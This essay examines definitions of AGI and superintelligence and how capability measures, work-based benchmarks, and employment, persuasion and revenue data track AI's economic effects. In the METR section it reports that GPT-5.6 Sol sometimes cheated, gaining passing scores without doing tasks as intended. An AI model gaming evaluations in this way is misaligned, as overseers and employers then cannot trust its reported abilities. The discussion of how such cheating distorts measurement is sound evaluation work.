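In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

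A phrase like that can work in a public appeal, because readers understand what kind of machine the signatories want to prevent. As a legal trigger, it would apply too late. The definition would exclude a system that was far better than any person at hacking and biology but could not untangle a rope in a picture. The signatories want companies to stop before they build superintelligence, so a law based on their statement would need an earlier trigger. Lawmakers could use thresholds like OpenAI's for self-improvement.

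President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures requires anyone to decide whether a system is superintelligent. An auditor, for example, can check whether a company followed its own rules, though the audit will be only as demanding as those rules.

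### A procedure for judging definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to examine a definition of AGI before anyone relies on it to settle a claim. The procedure gives a definition a low, partial or high mark on each of five points:

- whether it leads to a test whose result competent people would accept
- whether it fixes a wide range of tasks in advance
- whether it states how independently the system must act
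- whether it specifies the people or standard to compare the system with
- whether its results stay comparable over time

There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The 2019 version of the Microsoft clause would do poorly on this audit even if its definition of AGI had been perfect.

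Aguilera Briones applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of a common argument from 2023 to 2025, not a quotation.

| Kind of definition | What it measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
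| Economic | Work that AI can take over from people | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of capability | Position on DeepMind's earlier scale | Does not pass; the models were at the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Match with a full profile of human abilities | Does not pass, because of weak long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency | Skill at unfamiliar tasks | Does not pass; the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
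| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects a single definition | Gives no verdict |

Part of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use it for someone who is proficient across the whole range of mental abilities, but the claim only requires a system to beat such a person on many tasks. A listener may therefore assume the system has that full range of proficiency when it has only met the easier standard.

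This exercise has considerable limits. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them, worded the claim and gave all the marks, and nobody has tested whether other people would give the same marks. A second grouping led to a similar result, but Aguilera Briones made that one too. The performance verdict is also close to true by construction, because a claim about success on chosen tasks will naturally score well under a definition that counts such success.

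The 24% is also out of date and can no longer count against the best models, which now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. A supporter of the learning-efficiency definition would have to accept that result or move to a newer test. Aguilera Briones gives that kind of definition only a partial mark for stability because scores on successive versions of a test are not comparable. The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that one set of results can satisfy one definition of AGI and fail another. Brockman's "generally smarter than humans" would do badly on at least two of the five points because it doesn't specify a test or which humans it means.

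How well a definition scores also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones wants definitions that can settle public disputes, but accepts that one meant to trigger early protection could reasonably allow more false alarms. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". That would be a defect in a contract, because either side could exploit it, but in a safety rule it lets the company act before anyone has counted the systems at risk.

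Most governments don't help write these definitions. Aguilera Briones cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that account for about 6.6% of global economic output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. These countries can't easily build rivals to Astra, but they can afford to examine the standards that come with it, and they can reject those that don't suit them. A health ministry, for instance, could accept OpenAI's Critical rating as a warning and still pay for its own test of whether the model can break into the software its hospitals use.

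## Terms defined by the tasks and work an AI can do

Breaking into hospital software is a specific ability, so a health ministry can test whether a model can do it to its own hospitals. Several definitions of advanced AI are meant to be equally specific about work. They are based on the tasks a system can do, how well it does them and sometimes what it costs, but not on how it thinks. In an early example, the employment test, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested judging machines by how many ordinary human jobs they could do. The AGI Society includes it in its list of proposed tests.

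### Milestones defined by work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition once had a practical role, because the company also promised in the charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI and more on the present.

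Testing whether a system meets the charter definition would require listing all economically valuable work, comparing the system with people at each kind, and deciding how to measure "most", such as by working hours, wages or occupations. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of time, physical work takes up about 45% of hours. Software without a body would then have to outperform people at more than 90% of all other work to reach half of the total. Measuring by wages would probably lower this threshold, because the workers whom robots could replace earn less than average.

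In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant its definition to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system may have to be in use before it produces any economic value. For example, a model that could do a notary's work perfectly would produce no economic value if the law required a human notary. They would assess a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

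A definition can be easy to check and still be a poor one. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A bank statement would show the result, but a system could pass through one lucky investment, and a system that pursued only profit might cheat its customers.

Researchers who survey their colleagues about the future of AI often use a stricter milestone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Nobody could check every task to confirm that HLMI exists, but one task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to show that it does not.

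Transformative AI is a milestone defined by its effects on society. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later separated AI that irreversibly changes one area of life from AI that changes most important areas, and reserved the comparison with the industrial revolution for a third, "radically transformative" kind. Settling any of these claims would require a historical record of how people lived and worked before and after the change, so a government that waited for that record before retraining workers would start after they had lost their jobs.

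Counting the tasks that AI could take over gives an earlier signal. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but whether it was right depends on what counts as feasible. Anthropic now estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, but this includes tasks that robots can do only in limited settings.

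### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, wanted to replace a single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks it does at that standard. Their examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
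| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Above level 1, testers compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English prose with that of fluent English writers. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A model that proves theorems better than 99% of mathematicians but does most other skilled work worse than the median professional would still be at level 1.

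The grid shows how much existing definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI at level 1, Legg's definition at level 2 and OpenAI's charter definition at level 4. Two people who agree about everything a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Testers need a list of tasks and a pass mark to decide whether a system has reached a level, but Morris and colleagues supply neither. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good at everything, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. Burnell and colleagues later supplied part of what was missing with their ten faculties and human comparison groups. The grid's generality scale is also crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that it offers only "narrow" and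 "general", and they propose five degrees instead.

### How wording moves a forecast

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two milestones that seem almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

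*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task, a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. They gave full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do every occupation, a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, about 70 years later. The two forecasts should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

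The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that they would miss when asked about "every task". The 2017 survey had a similar gap, so it is not limited to one year. The forecast for full automation was also unstable, and is now 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. An economist who quotes either date should include the question that respondents were asked.

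The words "more cheaply" can matter just as much. Anthropic finds that although robots can do most physical tasks, they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Two correct forecasts could therefore be decades apart if one covers what robots can do and the other covers what they can do at a competitive price.

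### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, does not require a list of occupations. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. Collect tasks with results that can be scored, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people as they do the tasks.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times.
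4. Fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 1.

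| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A firm that needed 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

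METR's 50% estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how unstable the measure becomes at that length. Sol sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The formula helps explain the size of the gap. With k at 1, a model that passes 41% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that passes 94% has a horizon of about 250 hours. Once a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve has to extend far beyond the tasks that people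 have timed.

Neither way of counting attempts that end in cheating measures Sol's ability properly. Such an attempt does not show whether Sol could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate Sol. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it did not do. An employer would want to know how often Sol cheats as well as how long its horizon is.

### Tests built from paid work

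For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Within each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all, including some in law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task includes some files and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

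For a public set of 220 tasks, professionals in the same occupation as a human expert compared the expert's work with the model's, without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, since Grok occasionally named itself. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders rated its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GDPval-AA, on which Astra fell behind Sol, ranks models against one another, so its results do not update that percentage.

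To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, most of them on the Upwork platform, and kept 240 projects. These include animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed and the finished human work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

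Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the human's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, the best system, the agent Manus, passed 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

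Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the test appeared. Some of the gain may come from a better harness, which now gives models professional design software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises each draft. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that a comparison Anthropic published in November gave 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

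These scores depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate matched the human one on older models. On two newer models, it passed more than twice as many projects as people did. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software, which current AI systems are weak at using. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

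### Why similar models score so differently

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in almost half of GDPval's comparisons. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closely related model from the same period, passed 2.1% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index.

Task length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for freelance work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median expert time for GDPval's public tasks at 2.34 hours, about a fifth of the median for the freelance projects. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped those projects by how long they took people, models did no worse on the longer ones.

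This finding also limits what a time horizon can predict. METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is roughly true of programming. On the freelance projects, models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software may therefore fail at a one-hour job in music.

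The kind of work is a better explanation. Models are good at text, spreadsheets and code, which are common in office jobs, but many freelance projects require the worker to look at or listen to the result and correct it. When Mazeika and colleagues examined rejected work, they found videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and houses that looked different from one view to the next. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt files and 36% were incomplete.

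Judging may add to the difference. GDPval's graders did not know which work was done by a human, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators know that the reference work was. This knowledge may make them stricter with the AI's work, but stricter judging would not explain failures such as an eight-second video.

### Tasks, weights and jobs

These tests depend on a choice of weights, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. OpenAI favoured occupations with high total pay, METR mostly chose technical tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues chose work that people sell online. Different weights can also produce different rankings from the same results. In the first Remote Labor Index results, Grok 4 passed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. But GPT-5's successful projects were worth $1,180 in total and Grok 4's $858, so GPT-5 ranks higher if each project counts in proportion to its price.

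An AI can produce acceptable work and still cost more than it saves. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, and the average project had cost about $633. Suppose a client tried the model on every project, the model spent the full $150 each time, and its successes were of average value. At a 15.8% success rate, the client would pay $150 per project to save about $100. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the client would pay the same amount to save about $261. This leaves out the cost of checking the work, but shows how a fairly modest rise in a score could turn a loss into a profit.

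Test tasks are also more self-contained than jobs. The freelance projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval's tasks state everything the worker needs to know, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less of that context. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect scores to rise with practical usefulness but argue that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

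Epoch AI responded by testing models on its own staff's work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to find the relevant background themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. The test covers one research organisation, so a law firm can learn little from it about its own work. But the firm could copy the method and get better evidence about its own jobs than any published score could provide.

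### GPT-6 Astra and its successors as workers

Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average score on Epoch AI's tasks in October, at 65%. How useful their work is depends on where they lost points. An employee can quickly correct the colours in a chart, but might have to redo a research plan based on the wrong question.

Partial credit may also explain some of the confusion about Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. OpenAI reported 59.3%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a pass rate of 42.6% and an average score of 73.1% for a single set of runs. OpenAI may have used a different version or harness, so its figure is not directly comparable with Snorkel AI's. The pass rate is the more useful measure for an employer who needs finished work. Three models have higher pass rates than Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest at 45.9%.

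Astra has not reached high-level machine intelligence, because it failed nearly four-fifths of the freelance projects that people had completed. Its results also do not support a claim of AGI under OpenAI's charter, because they cover only part of economically valuable work and Astra usually did worse than the professional on the Remote Labor Index.

DeepMind's "Competent" level is harder to rule out. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average and may well be better than the median skilled adult, so a system could lose to most of them and still be above that median. Testers would need scores from a broad sample of skilled adults on the same projects to settle the question.

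*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six of the newer models Epoch AI tested on its work tasks still fell short of the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

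## Which terms have tracked economic and social change

A model that falls short of the standard for an employee can still affect how many employees a firm hires. Governments and investors want a measure of AI that they can use to anticipate such effects, and they can choose among general indexes, profiles of abilities and tests based on paid work. The choice depends on predictive validity, which is how well a measure predicts later outcomes such as revenue, employment or public opinion. A term tracks change well if its measure predicts these outcomes better than rival measures do. The measurement has to come before the outcome, because researchers can fit almost any measure to a rise that has already happened. The measure should also predict the outcome better than the simplest forecast, which assumes that the present rate of change will continue.

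### The steps between ability and effect

A model has to be able to do a task, and do it reliably, before it can affect the economy. Then someone has to turn it into a product that people use, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Final output, such as finished software or treated patients, changes last. A measure of an early step will mislead forecasters if a later step delays the final output.

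Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor set out a theory of these steps in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan argues that reorganising work is the slowest step, takes decades and has barely begun. Factory owners first used electricity as a substitute for steam and gained little. It took them about 40 years to learn that they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line.

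Narayanan also separates reliability from accuracy. An AI agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so the firm couldn't use it unsupervised for any of them. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A forecast of automation based on accuracy would therefore have been much too high if employers cared mainly about reliability.

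Translation supports the theory too. Narayanan says that AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. One explanation is that people want more translation when it is cheaper.

The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest, because Narayanan allows an exception for a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. If change speeds up, a defender can say that the exception applied, so a forecaster would need to know in advance what counts as a break.

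### Why one slow task matters

Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks. If AI does nine of them instantly, the job takes one hour instead of ten. If AI does only five instantly, the job still takes five hours, however well AI does those five.

More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, then:

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s/k

The next table shows how many times faster the whole job becomes.

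| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is twice as fast | AI is ten times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI does half the tasks in a job ten times as fast, further improvement at those tasks has little effect compared with learning the others. The range of tasks a model can do is therefore a better guide to its effect on whole jobs than its skill at its best tasks.

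The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work and assumes that their own tasks don't grow. Narayanan thinks they do grow, at least in software, where someone still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. By the first row of the table, instant coding would make that engineer at most 1.5 times faster.

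### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to check this reasoning, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

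| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests, or changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Better tools raised releases by more than the 10% achieved with the earliest generation alone. But anyone judging the economic effect by the amount of code would have expected far more releases than developers delivered.

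Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It is low for flour and eggs in a cake and high for butter and margarine. They estimate it at 0.25 for the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which is very low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output Y depends on AI's output X and human effort H:

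Y = [ ½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³ ]^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1 and only X rises, doubling X increases finished output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten increases output by 26%, and raising X further adds less than one percentage point, however large X becomes.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

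*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

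AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods suggested average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

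Work then piled up at code review. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. AI programs reviewed most of the rest. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

He and colleagues also tested whether output jumped when Anthropic released better models. Three real release dates seemed to have an effect, but so did a made-up one in August 2025, when no new model came out. The models were improving while developers were using them more and learning how to use them, and the researchers could not separate these causes with the data they had. Even detailed records from one company therefore do not show how much a gain in capability alone adds to output.

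The gains also varied with the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The developers had the same tools in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from a score for the model alone.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, extend the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They divide production into physical work and "intelligence" work, meaning anything a person could do remotely. Surgery requires much thought but counts as physical because the surgeon has to be there. If the two kinds of work complement each other, adding more intelligence while physical production stays the same brings smaller and smaller gains, which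 they call intelligence saturation. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates this with a baseball player who can't hit a ball that is out of reach, however clever he is.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, automation first raises wages and then lowers them, as workers who lose remote jobs compete for physical ones. If the supply of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and eventually level off. If virtual products can easily replace physical ones, output can grow without limit even when physical production is fixed.

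The simulation shows what follows from complementarity but does not test whether the economy works that way. Much of the supporting evidence concerns people, such as the finding that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. This is weak evidence about AI, because a person with a high IQ differs in many ways from a million copies of a model. The paper's main contribution is to identify why some people expect an economic explosion and others expect modest growth. They may disagree about how easily virtual work can replace physical work, which economists could try to measure.

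Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked a similar question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence when its other inputs stay the same. Slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, laws, human habits and the limits of physics can all reduce these returns. A brilliant system might design a drug in an afternoon but would still have to wait for patients to respond to it. Amodei was more optimistic than Narayanan about how soon AI could get around such limits, for example by inventing better experiments.

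His approach keeps the word "intelligence" and avoids the assumption that more of it always leads to proportionate change. But a forecaster applying it to drug development would need to know how long trials last, how many patients they require and which trials a regulator might let companies shorten. These facts would affect the forecast more than a refined definition of intelligence would.

### Use and profit

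Adoption is more closely related to economic effects than ability is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But such a figure counts someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as someone who uses AI all day at work. The US Census Bureau's regular survey measures AI use by firms, so its figures are not comparable with a count of people.

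Widespread use of AI does not guarantee a matching benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced ones got the productivity gains. A company that judged benefit by counting users would have wrongly credited the gains to less experienced programmers. A study by He and colleagues found fairly similar gains across seniority levels at a single company, so the Utrecht pattern may not hold everywhere.

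In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was almost unchanged from a year earlier. The survey had 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Even in software engineering, where models are strong, only 10% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents beyond trials.

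These answers fit the bottleneck theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey collected opinions about productivity and profit without measuring either, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Jobs for young workers

Payroll records provide the closest thing to a real test of a capability term. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Their main measure of exposure, published by other researchers in 2024, rates how far language models could take over the tasks in each occupation. It describes particular kinds of work and can be used without deciding whether a model is intelligent.

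Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022 to June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, the month before the researchers first reported the pattern. Hiring of young people thus continued to weaken in the occupations rated most exposed.

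Exposure ratings would have been a poor guide to employment as a whole. Employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. To explain the difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell mainly where people used AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where people used it to help them work. The usage records thus added information to the exposure rating.

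The study has had critics from the start (Fortune, 2026), and some doubts remain. The shortfall shrinks after accounting for education, and exposed occupations had sometimes diverged from others before ChatGPT existed. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that results adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

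Brynjolfsson and colleagues address several rival explanations. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they account for remote work or exclude technology firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. The pattern looks real, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown how much of it AI caused.

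The study also used several other exposure measures. One of these, by Edward Felten and colleagues, starts from human abilities such as memory and comprehension, and another starts from what people actually ask a chatbot to do. The gap persisted with these measures, which makes the finding more credible but gives no reason to prefer tasks to abilities. The measures could be compared to see which forecast employment best, but the researchers used the alternatives to check their result and did not make that comparison.

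### Persuasion and public opinion

AI could also change society by influencing what people believe and how they vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

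The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Another of the experiments suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how quickly, rather than from greater intelligence. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Without these limits, the AI sent messages of about 300 words almost instantly, which let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and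 the number of accurate claims explained less. A general score for the model would not have predicted the result, because the model was the same with and without the limits.

Changing opinions in an experiment is also different from changing society. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

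How many voters an AI talks to may matter more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign's AI talks to 1% of the electorate and moves each of those voters by 2 points, average opinion moves by 0.02 points. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.04, while talking to 10% of voters would raise it to 0.2. The conversations in the policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid, so reaching 10% of voters could be difficult. Someone forecasting the effect on an election would need to know how many people the system will talk to, how often, and whether the opposing campaign has one too.

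### The general index and revenue

Some evidence also favours a general measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. None of the task-based measures has such a simple relationship with revenue.

However, revenue and the index have both been rising over time. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year in the index, and at that rate "tenfold per 15 points" is nearly the same as "tenfold every 13 months", which could have been forecast without testing a model. Data centres' electricity use has also been rising, and might fit the revenue just as well.

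A better test would compare companies whose models improved at different rates over the same period. Suppose one company's best model gains 20 points on the index in a year and another's gains 10. If revenue follows the index, the first company's revenue should grow about 22-fold and the second's less than fivefold. If both grow about tenfold, the index predicts revenue growth no better than elapsed time does. Researchers would have to repeat this for many companies and periods, because a price cut or a popular product could produce either result in a single comparison.

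The AI Futures Project warns that revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers and on its profit margins, so it does not treat the relationship as a law. The group expects fivefold to sevenfold annual growth, which is lower than the past relationship implies.

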